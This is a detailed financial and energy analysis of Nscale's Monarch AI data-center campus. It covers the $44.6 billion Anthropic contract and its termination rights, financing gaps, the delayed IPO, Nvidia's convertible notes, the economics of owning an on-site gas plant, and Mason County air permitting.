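Anthropic's contract would bring Nscale $44.6 billion over six years. Spread evenly, that is about $620 million a month, more than four times what Nscale earned in the whole first half of 2026. Without the contract, Nscale would depend on Microsoft for most of its future revenue. According to 李, Microsoft and Anthropic make up about 85% of Nscale's $103 billion in contracts, of which only $2.6 billion was active at the end of August.

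Anthropic depends on Nscale much less than Nscale depends on Anthropic. Anthropic has also signed deals worth about $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, according to Capelouto. Its computing commitments came to $517 billion over 11 months, according to a headline on the site that published 李's article. The Monarch contract would be about 9% of that amount, but it is 43% of Nscale's total.

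### How Anthropic could end the contract

Anthropic can end the Monarch contract if Nscale does not secure financing or does not get the project running on time. Nscale disclosed this in its IPO filing, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese account of a December 3 press report. 李's summary of Bloomberg's reporting broadly agrees. It describes milestones and strict standards for continuous supply, and says Anthropic may be able to terminate if Nscale misses them. It adds that in September Nscale had no binding financing commitment for the project.

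The right to leave over financing therefore seems well established, though neither account gives the date by which Nscale must have the money. Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion for Anthropic's data center and wrote in an updated filing that it "will require additional capital", as Dina (2026) reported in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. A deadline in early 2027 would be a serious threat for that reason, while one a year later would give Nscale much more time.

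Such a term is reasonable for Anthropic. If it plans its models around 460 megawatts of computing, it needs to know early if the building will never exist, so that it can look elsewhere. But the term creates a circular problem for Nscale. Lenders want a firm contract before they lend, because Anthropic's payments will repay the loans, but the contract is not fully firm until they have lent. Developers usually get around this by preparing the loans and the customer contract together, so that each takes full effect when the other does. Once the loans are in place, Anthropic should no longer be able to leave over a lack of financing, but it would keep its other grounds for leaving.

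Some possible causes of a late start are outside Nscale's control. The state could delay the air permit, Hope Gas could finish the pipeline late, or Nvidia could ship the chips late. Nscale warned investors that it could still face delays in the newest chips despite its close relationship with Nvidia, 李 reported. It is unclear whether the contract gives Nscale extra time for delays that others cause.

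The standards for continuous supply will matter after operations begin, because Monarch will have no grid power to fall back on. If too many engines were out of service, Anthropic would presumably pay less, and it could leave if the shortages were bad enough.

Anthropic may not want to leave even if it gains the right to, because it would have to find 460 megawatts elsewhere at short notice, and other AI campuses are running late too. But if the price of renting Vera Rubin chips has fallen by the time Nscale misses a deadline, Anthropic could still use that right to ask for a discount.

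A delay would be expensive even if Anthropic stayed. Each month of delay would postpone about $620 million of revenue while Nscale paid interest on its debt, and the chips would be a month older when they began generating revenue.

### Talks on a second deal

In October, Nscale was negotiating to sell Anthropic more computing capacity in a deal that could also be worth about $45 billion. Bloomberg first reported the talks on October 19, and a person familiar with them confirmed the report to Reuters, according to Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026).

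By early December, nothing public indicated that the two companies had signed. A December 4 article by 东方财富网 still put the value of the Anthropic contract at $44.6 billion and didn't mention a second one. Talks over a deal this large can easily take more than seven weeks, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that they failed.

At the price of the first deal, $45 billion would buy about 460 megawatts, or one more building at Monarch. That makes the campus a natural site for the second deal, especially since Microsoft's exit left two buildings there without a known customer. Together, the two deals would use about 920 of the first phase's 1,350 megawatts. However, a second contract with similar termination rights would add more to Nscale's headline total than to its security. It would also make the company more dependent on Anthropic and give it another building to finance.

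### What delay cost Nscale at Loughton

The day before the news of those talks, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of another Nscale project, in Loughton, northeast of London. Nscale had announced the site in September 2025 and planned to install 23,040 GPUs there by the first quarter of 2027, using 50 megawatts at first with room to grow to 90. Grid officials then told Nscale that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026).

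The delay became public in July, when The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* reported that Nscale had discussed fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity, with their maker Bloom Energy. Three months later, Microsoft had withdrawn.

The Loughton site has lost its main customer. Nscale responded that its relationship with Microsoft remained "strong and long-term", its other contracts were unaffected and it was still looking for another source of power for the site.

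The lost revenue is probably around $3 billion to $4 billion. At the $120,000 per GPU that Microsoft agreed to pay elsewhere, Loughton's chips would have brought in about $2.8 billion. Wheatley gives a reported total of $24 billion for Microsoft's contracts at four sites, including Loughton. Subtracting the known values for the other three leaves $3.8 billion for Loughton. The $43.8 billion in the September filing may still have included the Loughton revenue.

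Nscale has replaced lost customers before. When OpenAI did not finalize a deal for the Norwegian site, Microsoft took the space, and when Microsoft left Monarch, Anthropic took the first building. In both cases, Nscale could offer the next customer electricity within a year or two. It can't do that at Loughton unless it finds another source of power.

Microsoft left Loughton over the date of the power supply, which is a good argument for generating power on site. But Anthropic would have a similar reason to leave Monarch if the gas plant were late, and its contract is worth more than ten times as much as Microsoft's at Loughton.

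### Monarch's capacity by status

Anthropic's 460 megawatts are about 34% of the computing planned for the first phase and 7% of the 6.7 gigawatts that Shapiro expected from the full campus. None of it is running yet. Nscale's five operating data centers are in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, according to Deutscher.

| Status in early December 2026 | Capacity at Monarch | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for 2031 | About 8 gigawatts of power | Target for the full campus, including the first phase |
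| Planned for the first half of 2028 | 2 gigawatts of power | Enough for about 1.35 gigawatts of computing |
| Under letter of intent | Probably none | Microsoft's letter covered up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing, but it reportedly walked away |
| Under contract | About 460 megawatts of computing | Anthropic, for six years from late 2027, with rights to terminate |
| First phase without a known contract | About 890 megawatts of computing | A second Anthropic deal could take about half |
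| In operation | None | Crews were still preparing the ground in September |

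## What the campus costs and who is to finance it

Anthropic can leave Monarch if Nscale doesn't raise the money to build it. The first phase will probably cost between $70 billion and $90 billion. By early December 2026, Nscale had not announced a loan for this phase and had postponed the share offering meant to help pay for it.

### The $71 billion estimate

Monarch's cost is sometimes given as $71 billion, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The closest match is on Nscale's web page for the campus, which lists a planned investment of "more than $69 billion". Exchange rates might explain the difference. In August, Sævold said in Norway that the campus would cost 640 billion kroner, which is $69 billion at 9.3 kroner to the dollar and $71 billion at 9.0.

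Nscale put the investment at "more than $20 billion" on an earlier version of the page. The first phase has since grown only from 1.35 to 1.38 gigawatts of computing, so Nscale probably raised the figure by including the chips. Measured AI took the $20 billion to be the cost of the campus and its power plant, and estimated that the servers would cost roughly another $50 billion "for about a gigawatt", which makes about $70 billion in total.

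The $69 billion almost certainly covers only the first phase. It works out to $50 billion per gigawatt of computing, and at that rate the 6.7 gigawatts Shapiro expects from the full campus would cost about $335 billion.

But $69 billion may be too low even for the first phase. Anthropic's 460 megawatts are exactly a third of 1.38 gigawatts, so its building should cost about $23 billion. Yet Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion for it. The first building may have to carry costs that the other two will share, and the $30 billion may include interest during construction. Another possibility is that the servers cost $50 billion per gigawatt, as Measured AI's wording also allows, rather than $50 billion for the whole phase:

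| | Servers at $50 billion in total | Servers at $50 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power plant | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Servers | $50 billion | $69 billion |
| **First phase** | **$70 billion** | **$89 billion** |
| One of the three buildings | $23 billion | $30 billion |

The higher estimate fits the $30 billion better, but the lower one fits Nscale's published total and implies a plausible $6.7 million to $8.3 million per rack of 72 GPUs.

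On either estimate, the servers make up more than 70% of the cost. Nscale doesn't appear to have published how the $20 billion is split between the buildings and the power plant. The total probably excludes the gas pipeline, since Hope Gas is investing the $250 million for that.

### How AI data centers are normally paid for

A company like Nscale has three main ways to pay for a data center. The first is raising equity, which means selling shares in itself. The company doesn't have to repay shareholders, but they own part of any profit and lose their money first if the project fails.

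The company can also ask the customer to pay part of the price in advance. This prepayment works like a loan, usually without interest, that the company repays by providing computing.

Lenders usually provide most of the money. They secure the loan on the chips and the customer's payments, and can take over both if the borrower defaults. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes a typical case, a "delayed draw" loan for chips that European customers had already contracted to use. Nscale draws the money in stages as it installs the hardware, so it doesn't pay interest on the full $1.4bn while waiting for deliveries.

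Lenders care a great deal about who the customer is, because chips are poor collateral. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* points out that there are few good indices of GPU rental prices and no active resale market from which to estimate what used GPUs will be worth. Lenders therefore look for an investment-grade customer, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, or for a backstop from a company of that quality, which is a promise to step in if the expected customers don't buy the capacity. For example, under its deal with the AI cloud company Nebius, Meta agreed to buy any of the covered capacity that Nebius fails to sell. This lets Nebius borrow on the strength of Meta's credit, as one of its executives told The Information.

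Nscale has shown it can borrow this way. On August 31 Nscale (2026) announced two delayed draw loans, of up to $1.85 billion for its Texas campus and up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. Both received investment-grade ratings. The Texas loan comes to less than $18,000 for each of the campus's roughly 104,000 GPUs, far less than such a chip costs. Unless the loan covers only part of the campus, Nscale must be getting much of the money elsewhere, perhaps through advance payments from Microsoft.

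### What Monarch has so far

Monarch has a customer contract that could support a loan, but it has not secured one. Nscale disclosed in its S-1 of September 18 that nobody had yet committed financing for the Anthropic agreements, according to Rijo, and no commitment had become public by early December.

There is also no known prepayment from Anthropic. *What the Price Believes* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) mentions $19.2 billion of "customer cash to come" for Nscale as a whole. That is less than a fifth of the value of Nscale's contracts, so it may mean advance payments rather than all future revenue, but it isn't clear how much of it, if any, relates to Monarch.

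That leaves money Nscale has raised for general use. In March, Nscale (2026) announced the $2 billion Series C share sale, led by Aker and 8090 Industries. This confirms that 8090 was on both sides of the AIPCorp purchase, since it had co-founded AIPCorp and co-led Nscale's funding round one week before Nscale agreed to buy the company.

In July Nscale also arranged a $900 million revolving credit line, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit. The Next Web's *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* names Monarch as one likely use, though Nscale had not disclosed what it would fund first.

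| Money raised or planned | Amount | Available for Monarch? |
|---|---|---|
| Series C shares | $2 billion | Yes, if not already spent |
| Revolving credit | $900 million | Probably |
| Convertible notes | $3.36 billion | Yes |
| Loans for Texas and North Carolina | About $3 billion | No |
| Loan for European contracts | $1.4 billion | Mostly not |
| Share offering | Up to $3 billion | Yes, but postponed to 2027 |

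The three funding sources that Nscale already has and could use at Monarch total about $6.3 billion, around a fifth of the amount needed for Anthropic's building. Nscale also needs this money for its other sites and to cover its losses.

The contract looks large enough to support the borrowing. If lenders put up 80% of the $30 billion, or $24 billion, at 8% interest, repaid over the six years of the contract, Nscale would owe them about $5.2 billion a year and receive up to $7.4 billion a year from Anthropic. At 12%, it would owe $5.8 billion a year. Either way, there should be enough left for gas, maintenance and staff, and Nscale would still own the power plant at the end.

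The remaining $6 billion is harder to raise. The convertible notes and a full $3 billion share offering would just about cover it if Nscale spent the money on nothing else. If lenders put up only 70% of the cost, Nscale would need $9 billion. Lenders might well be that cautious, since they would also bear the risk that Monarch's new off-grid power plant starts late.

### The accounts in the S-1

Nscale's revenue rose from $10.4 million in the first half of 2025 to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, when it had a net loss of $1.02 billion.

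Running the data centers accounts for only a small part of that loss. Rijo lists $189.6 million for the direct cost of providing the service, before depreciation, and $51.3 million for product and technology. Together these exceed revenue by about $100 million, so about $920 million of the loss has other causes.

Interest can't account for much of the loss, because Nscale had only $137.4 million of debt at the end of June. Depreciation, the yearly loss of value on equipment, was probably larger. If each of the 25,000 or so running chips cost $50,000 with its share of the rack and lasted four years, depreciation would be about $156 million for the half-year. Most of the loss must come from other items. The most likely are pay and administration, including shares given to staff, and accounting charges on promises whose cost rises with Nscale's value, such as the earn-out it owed Aker. Such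 charges don't use up cash, so the company may have been spending money much more slowly than it was recording losses.

Still, the direct costs were a bad sign. Nscale spent $1.35 on providing its service for every dollar of revenue, up from 75 cents a year earlier. It may have been renting data center space before the chips there were generating revenue, in which case the ratio should improve as more of them come into use.

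Dina reports preliminary figures from the amended filing of November 12, which show revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting the first half gives about $167 million of revenue and $670 million of losses for the third quarter. Debt had jumped to $5.5 billion by the end of September. If that includes the first $2.36 billion of the convertible notes, as it normally would, most of the other $3.1 billion is probably loans for chips.

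Nscale's contracts have grown much faster than its business:

| Date in the filings | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion |
| August 31, 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion |
| November 12, 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion |

The active share rose from 2.5% to 6% in ten weeks, which is encouraging. But to deliver $105.8 billion over about six years, Nscale would have to earn an average of nearly $18 billion a year, more than 25 times its third-quarter rate. The November total also rules out a second $45 billion Anthropic contract by that date, because a second contract would have pushed the total to about $150 billion.

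### The convertible notes and Nvidia

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares under agreed conditions, in this case when Nscale lists on the stock exchange. On September 25 Nscale closed a $3.36 billion round, a little short of the $3.5 billion it had sought (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). Third Point, a hedge fund, led the round, and Apollo, Citadel, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and, once again, 8090 Industries also took part.

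Earlier reports had put the round at $3.1 billion. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but the simplest reason would be that investors added about $260 million before it closed.

The $3.36 billion consisted of $2.36 billion up front and $1 billion that Nvidia was to pay in mid-November. Nscale's first filing disclosed only the $1 billion November payment from Nvidia, but the November filing put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion, Dina reports. If the total hasn't changed, Nvidia also supplied $1 billion of the upfront payment and accounts for about 60% of a round that Third Point nominally led. There appears to be no public confirmation that Nvidia made the November payment.

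The notes convert at a discount of at least 10% to the price in the share offering. At a 15% discount, the $3.36 billion would convert into shares worth about $3.95 billion, which is 13% of a company valued at $30 billion but 25% of one valued at $16 billion. A low valuation would therefore heavily dilute Nscale's existing shareholders.

The conversion price is capped at a valuation of $30 billion. Stanciuc notes that nobody had explained what the cap would mean if Nscale listed at the $35 billion it reportedly wanted. It should favor the noteholders, who would get shares at a price set for a $30 billion company.

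Nvidia also sells Nscale its chips, so much of the money it invests is likely to come back as orders. The arrangement can be sensible for both sides, since Nscale gets cash that cautious investors might not provide and Nvidia gets another large customer that doesn't design its own chips. But Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of Nscale's prospects than the same sum from a pension fund would be. The servers for Monarch's first phase alone would cost $50 billion or more. If Nvidia made even 20 cents of profit on each of those dollars, it would earn $10 billion, five times what it would lose if its notes became worthless.

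Nscale is one of Nvidia's many investments in companies that buy its chips. Nvidia holds about $99 billion of shares in these companies, according to Stanciuc. It will get non-voting shares in Nscale, so it won't gain formal control. Nscale warned investors that Nvidia has no duty to give it priority for chips, better prices or early access to new products.

Nscale's dependence on Nvidia became more of a concern when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day of the November filing. Investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals afterwards, and The Information reported, according to Dina, that deals at Nscale depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace. A slowdown might not affect the $2 billion already committed, but it would make it harder for Nscale to turn to Nvidia again for the Anthropic building.

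### The share offering slips to 2027

Nscale had planned to list in New York by the end of 2026. After Microsoft pulled out of the Loughton project in October, Wheatley wrote that the listing could be at risk. On November 10 The Telegraph reported that executives were considering delaying it until the following year, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). Nscale still filed its amended S-1 two days later, so it had not ruled out listing in 2026.

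By December 3, Nscale had postponed its listing to 2027. The Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网) cited people familiar with the plans as saying that Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, though the date could still change. Another Eastmoney article, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes the delay to investors' wavering confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway. Shares in two similar companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, had fallen sharply in November.

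Price was a problem too. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. If that range includes the shares that noteholders would receive, everyone else's shares would be worth about $12 billion to $15 billion, roughly what they were worth in March, or less. In that case, the sellers of AIPCorp would have gained little or nothing by holding their shares.

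The delay holds up the $3 billion or so that the offering might raise, and it also makes further fundraising harder. A listed company can sell more shares or bonds more easily because it publishes regular accounts and has a market price. While it is unlisted, Nscale has to go back to private investors, who know how much it needs the money.

Nscale had previously said its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it disclosed that it would need more financing in 2027. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete, 东方财富网 reported. This suggests that Nscale can't wait indefinitely for a better price, though it doesn't mean the company is about to run out of money, since a company that has promised to build this much will always need more.

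### Is Nscale worth $35 billion?

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls Nscale "puny" beside its rivals, despite its rapid growth and large backlog. The *Financial Times* had raised a similar doubt, as *The Week* noted. Both concerns are about the gap between what Nscale has contracted to supply and what it has built. That gap is largest at Monarch, which accounts for over 40% of the contract total and has no finished building.

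Nscale has good arguments for the sites where construction is well advanced and Microsoft is the customer, but they are weaker for Monarch. It can reply that every data center company signs contracts before it builds, because lenders insist on it. It also has the two investment-grade loans, and its revenue for the first nine months was 14 times that of a year earlier. But the Texas loan was for up to $1.85 billion, whereas Anthropic's building needs 16 times as much, and Nscale has never built a power plant as large as Monarch's.

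In October, Cape Fear Advisors estimated from the S-1 that Nscale would be worth $16 billion if it delivered the contracts it has. By its analysis, anyone paying more is assuming that Monarch will fill with customers and that financing will follow. The range that investors reportedly suggested starts at $16 billion. They seem to be paying for the signed contracts but giving Nscale little credit for the two buildings at Monarch without a known customer.

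Even $16 billion may be too high, since that figure depends on Nscale delivering Anthropic's building. A valuation of $35 billion would be easier to defend if lenders had committed the money for the building. Another large contract would add to the backlog, but Nscale would also have to finance another building.

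## What a computing company gains by owning its power plant

Owning a power plant makes financing harder for Nscale, because the company has to raise several billion dollars that a utility or power company would otherwise spend. In return, it hopes to open Monarch years before a utility could supply it with power. For an AI data center, opening sooner is worth far more than cheap electricity. But a company can also get power quickly from an on-site plant that someone else owns.

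### The claim to be first

A vertically integrated company owns several successive stages of production, like a steelmaker with its own iron mines. In the headline of its March release, AIPCorp called the combined company the "World's First Vertically Integrated Energy-to-Compute AI Hyperscaler". Nscale also described a hyperscaler "Integrated from Energy to Compute" in its headline, but left out "first".

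AIPCorp's claim would be true only if Nscale were the first company to own a working power plant, use it to run a very large number of its own AI chips, and rent those chips to customers. In December 2026 Monarch had neither a working plant nor any running chips. Even at the finished campus, Nscale's integration would not extend to the fuel, since Hope Gas is to run the pipeline and other companies will produce the gas.

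Several companies had already done parts of this by March 2026:

- **Crusoe**, an American company founded in 2018, put generators and small data centers beside oil wells, where they ran on gas that the oil companies would otherwise have burned off. The computers mostly mined bitcoin. Crusoe later moved into renting out GPUs, and in 2025 it was already calling itself the industry's first vertically integrated AI infrastructure provider. That year it sold the bitcoin business, with about 270 megawatts of generation, but it kept ordering gas turbines for its AI campuses.
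- **xAI**, now part of SpaceX, turned to gas turbines in Memphis because the local grid could at first supply only part of the power its data center needed. It leased many of the turbines, and it used the computers for its own AI models. SpaceX has since agreed to sell computing to Anthropic.
- **Alphabet**, Google's parent company, agreed in December 2025 to buy the power developer Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt. Intersect builds power plants alongside data centers. Alphabet is a hyperscaler by anyone's definition, and its deal came three months before Nscale's.

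None of these companies had done exactly what Nscale plans. Crusoe's early sites were small, xAI was its own customer and leased much of its equipment, and Alphabet, like Nscale itself in March, had only agreed to buy a developer. If Monarch opens on time, Nscale may be the first company to rent out AI computing on this scale from its own off-grid plant. That would be a much narrower achievement than AIPCorp's headline suggests, and Crusoe or SpaceX could still do it first.

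### Plants, developers and supply contracts

"Owning the power" can mean quite different things:

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays for the plant | What the computing company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a plant | Nscale's plan for Monarch | The computing company | Control over construction and all the electricity |
| Owning a developer | Alphabet and Intersect | The computing company or its partners | Staff, sites and equipment orders that may become plants |
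| Leasing generators | xAI's early turbines in Memphis | The leasing company | Fast power from equipment it can later return |
| Signing a supply contract | Meta and Williams in Ohio | The power company | Electricity on agreed terms |

In 2025, the pipeline company Williams agreed to build and own about 400 megawatts of gas generation for Meta's data centers in Ohio, at a cost of about $1.6 billion. The generators are on site, as at Monarch, but Meta doesn't have to build or run them.

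Data Center Frontier argues that developers are starting to treat on-site generation as their main power supply, when they used to treat it as "interim bridge power" until the grid connection came. That helps explain why a computing company might want its own plant. A company that needs generators for twenty years has more reason to buy them than one that needs them for two years and can lease them.

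### Electricity is a small part of the price

Anthropic's contract is worth up to $44.6 billion over six years for 460 megawatts. If the computers drew that much power constantly, they would use about 24.2 million megawatt-hours, so Anthropic would be paying about $1,845 per megawatt-hour. Most of that is for the chips. The servers alone cost $690 to $950 per megawatt-hour, based on the earlier estimates of Monarch's cost.

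It is unclear whether the 460 megawatts cover only the computing or also the cooling. Kobie refers to "460MW of capacity", while EconoTimes describes the proposed second deal as covering a "460-megawatt data center", which could include the cooling. The figure more likely covers only the computing, because it is exactly a third of the computing planned for the first phase. If so, the power plant would have to supply about 600 megawatts to Anthropic's building at peak, a third of the campus's 1,800. That would lower the revenue to about $1,410 per megawatt-hour generated.

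The fuel costs very little by comparison. Gas averaged about $3.50 per million Btu in 2025 at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the main US pricing point, and it usually sells for less in Appalachia. An engine with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour needs 9 million Btu of gas for each megawatt-hour. At the Henry Hub price, that would cost about $32, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic would pay.

Paying $100 per megawatt-hour for electricity would hardly affect an AI company, but an aluminum smelter would probably lose money at that price. A smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours to make a metric ton of metal, so at $2,800 a ton its revenue is about $200 per megawatt-hour. It therefore makes sense for a smelter's owner to wait for cheap power.

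With on-site power, Nscale has to pay for the plant as well as the fuel. Williams's project in Ohio comes to about $4,000 per kilowatt supplied. Monarch might be cheaper because it is larger and uses one type of engine, so the table also shows a plant at half that price. Both cases assume 8% interest, constant running and $12 per megawatt-hour for maintenance.

| Cost of building the plant | Total cost per megawatt-hour if repaid over 20 years | If repaid over six years |
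|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per kilowatt | $67 | $93 |
| $4,000 per kilowatt | $90 | $142 |

American industrial customers paid an average of $80 to $90 per megawatt-hour in 2025. Monarch's electricity would be cheaper than that only if the plant were cheap to build and ran for much longer than Anthropic's contract. These numbers make AIPCorp's promise of "low-cost" infrastructure doubtful. But even at $142 per megawatt-hour, electricity would cost only about a tenth of the revenue, so Nscale can afford expensive power if it comes early.

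### What a delay costs

Anthropic would pay $44.6 billion over six years, or about $3.7 billion every six months. If the contract has a fixed end date, Nscale would lose that much by opening six months late. If the six years begin whenever the building opens, Nscale would receive the same payments six months later, which at 8% interest would reduce their value by about $1.3 billion.

The table compares the value of getting power sooner with the value of getting it at a lower price. It assumes that Anthropic's building draws a constant 600 megawatts and that Nscale delivers everything in the contract.

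| Change | Value to Nscale |
|---|---|
| Electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper for six years | $0.6 billion |
| Free gas for six years | $1.0 billion |
| Opening six months earlier, with the same payments | $1.3 billion |
| Opening six months earlier, with six extra months of payments | $3.7 billion |

Saving $20 per megawatt-hour for all six years is worth about as much as one month of Anthropic's payments. Even if opening a year sooner only brought the same payments forward, Nscale could pay about $100 more per megawatt-hour to do it and still roughly break even.

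These figures are for revenue, so they slightly overstate the lost profit, because Nscale would save some gas and maintenance while the building stood empty. It would save much more if it could also delay buying the chips. The worst case is a building full of new chips with no electricity. An off-grid campus is more exposed to this than most because it can't buy power while it waits.

Nscale's forecasts depended on speed. The Information reported in March that documents Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's fundraising showed revenue rising from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2027 if the AIPCorp deal went through. Nscale earned only $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026. The $30 billion forecast now looks out of reach, because all three buildings in Monarch's first phase would bring in about $22 billion over a full year at Anthropic's price, and the first is not due to open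 until late 2027.

### Why own the plant?

Monarch would come online quickly mainly because of its engines. Nscale said they would shorten "the path from site to live compute", and its adviser Stu Pann told The Information that they were "small and fast to deploy". But the engines would run just as well if Williams or another power company owned them.

The better argument for ownership is that Nscale has more to lose from a delay than anyone else. A power company supplying Anthropic's building at $90 per megawatt-hour would earn about $470 million a year, less than Nscale expects from Anthropic in a single month. A contract could make the supplier pay damages for being late, but no sensible supplier would agree to cover Nscale's full losses. The supplier might also move its engines or best engineers to a project that paid more, whereas Nscale can give Monarch priority if it owns the plant.

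A supplier would also have a great deal of bargaining power once the campus was running. Because Monarch is to have no grid connection, Nscale couldn't switch suppliers if the price went up. A long contract would protect Nscale in most disputes, but not all, and owning the plant avoids the problem altogether.

Nscale may also have had a simpler reason to buy AIPCorp. A power company that builds a plant for one customer needs to be confident that the customer will still be paying in ten or twenty years. Meta can offer that assurance, but Nscale is a young company with large losses and would probably have had to pay a high price or put down a large deposit. Buying AIPCorp let Nscale get an engine order and a certified site without first convincing a supplier that it was creditworthy, though it now has to convince lenders.

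The customer gains too. Measured AI points out that renting would have left the construction risk with Nscale and given Microsoft computing without using up its own places in the queue for grid connections. It adds that Nvidia guarantees part of the money at risk. Anthropic now has much the same advantage.

### The costs of ownership

A power plant's owner has to pay whatever the fuel costs. For Anthropic's building, each increase of a dollar per million Btu in the price of gas would add about $47 million a year. In August 2022 the price at Henry Hub averaged about $8.80, which would add roughly $250 million a year compared with 2025 prices. That is small beside Anthropic's payments of $7.4 billion, but the earlier estimate suggests Nscale would have only about $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion of that left for everything else after loan repayments. Nscale can reduce the risk by buying gas at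 a fixed price for several years or by passing the cost on to Anthropic. It is unclear whether it has done either.

A fixed price doesn't help if the gas stops flowing. In December 2022 a winter storm froze wells across Appalachia and cut the region's gas output just as demand rose. When gas runs short, a utility can turn to coal, nuclear or distant plants, but Monarch will have only its batteries and a small set of diesel generators.

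Nscale also has to buy spare engines, which make up a sixth of Monarch's main engines. At $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt supplied, the first-phase plant would cost between $3.6 billion and $7.2 billion, and the spares might account for $600 million to $1.2 billion of that. The regional grid keeps a similar proportion of spare capacity but shares it among many customers and power plants, so it gets more reliability for the money.

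Running a power plant takes different skills from running a data center. Nidhi Chappell, Nscale's president of AI infrastructure, told The Information that the company had "the experience and the recipe to scale". Her previous job running AI infrastructure at Microsoft makes that believable for the computers. Nscale is relying on the AIPCorp team for the power plant, and that team's leaders list operations and maintenance among their experience. The team could hire Caterpillar's dealer to service the engines, as many owners do, but Nscale will still have to schedule overhauls for 864 engines without leaving a building short of power.

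The two businesses would also fail together, since the chips earn nothing if the engines stop and the engines have little to power if the customer leaves. Even if Nscale later connected Monarch to the grid, the state's 10% limit on outside sales would prevent it from running the campus as an ordinary power plant. The second Anthropic deal would increase this risk because it would cover another data center at the same site, according to CNBC, as relayed by EconoTimes. A single gas interruption could then stop about $15 billion a year of computing.

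Anthropic's contract would end around late 2033 if the building opens on time. Well-maintained gas engines can run for 20 years or more, so most of the plant's working life would come after the contract. The first chips will be old by then, but if electricity is still scarce, a site with a working 2-gigawatt plant would be very attractive to the next customer. AIPCorp also said the law would let Monarch sell power to other industrial customers, which could move into the district. But if AI companies need less power by then, or can get it from the grid, Nscale may own a large plant that few customers want. Because of that risk, lenders will probably want their money back within six years, so the six-year column in the cost table may be closer to what Nscale pays.

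### The case for leaving power to someone else

Utilities and large power companies can usually borrow more cheaply than Nscale and wait longer to be repaid. A power company paying 6% interest over 20 years would need about $20 per megawatt-hour to recover the cost of a $2,000-per-kilowatt plant. Nscale, paying 8% over six years, would need about $49. Power companies also have trained operators and can share staff and spare parts among many plants.

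The difficulty with buying power from a utility is the wait for a connection. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, said very large new sites might wait up to seven years. At Loughton, grid officials offered Nscale enough power only in the 2030s, and Microsoft left. A wait that long could outlast a generation of chips, and no plausible saving on electricity would make up for the delay.

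A specialist building on site can be much faster. Williams planned to finish its Ohio project in the second half of 2026, less than two years after agreeing to build it. Nscale hopes to move about as fast at Monarch, but Williams had far more experience with gas. Hiring a specialist therefore looks better than owning a plant for a company with Meta's credit. Nscale's case for ownership depends more on its weak credit and the site AIPCorp had already prepared.

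Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long Monarch would have waited for a grid connection. The wait might have been shorter in Mason County than in northern Virginia, because the county is in a region of large power plants, including a big coal plant that The Information notes is just across the Ohio River. State law exempted Monarch from negotiating with the local utility first, so the utility may never have made a firm offer to compare with the gas plant. If the utility could have connected the campus by 2029, Nscale is taking on these risks to save a year or two. The time saved could still be worth billions of dollars, but only if the gas plant opens on schedule.

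Nscale could also combine the two approaches by opening the campus on engine power and connecting to the grid later. The engines would then become the backup, and a gas interruption would no longer shut down the whole campus. xAI did something similar in Memphis, starting on turbines and adding grid power as it became available. Nscale would have to pay for both supplies, but at Anthropic's price, a grid connection that prevented one month of lost service would save about $620 million.

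## Air pollution, land and money for Mason County

Owning the power plant also makes Nscale responsible for its exhaust. The state's preliminary review found that the plant could release about 619 short tons (2,000 pounds each) of hazardous air pollutants a year, including about 299 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Muddy floodwater from the construction site has already flowed into a neighborhood. The state treasurer's office estimates that Monarch and a second planned data center could bring local schools about $90 million a year.

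### The air permit

The Division of Air Quality, part of WVDEP, decides whether Nscale may build the plant. Its engineers check the application against state and federal limits and publish a preliminary finding. After the 30-day comment period, during which it may hold a public meeting, the division issues or refuses the permit. Opponents can appeal to the state's Air Quality Board, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Despite public pushback, West Virginia approves air quality permits*, which covers a similar project in Mingo County.

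Meadows reports that the preliminary review found Monarch's plant can meet air-quality requirements. That finding makes approval likely, but it is weak evidence that the plant would be clean, because the division checks only whether a plant meets legal limits. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *AIR QUALITY PERMIT NOTICE* (2025) reports the same finding for a biomass plant near Point Pleasant. The state approved that plant in November 2025 despite heavy opposition (Tony, 2025, *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition*). The state also approved the Mingo County project after dozens of people objected.

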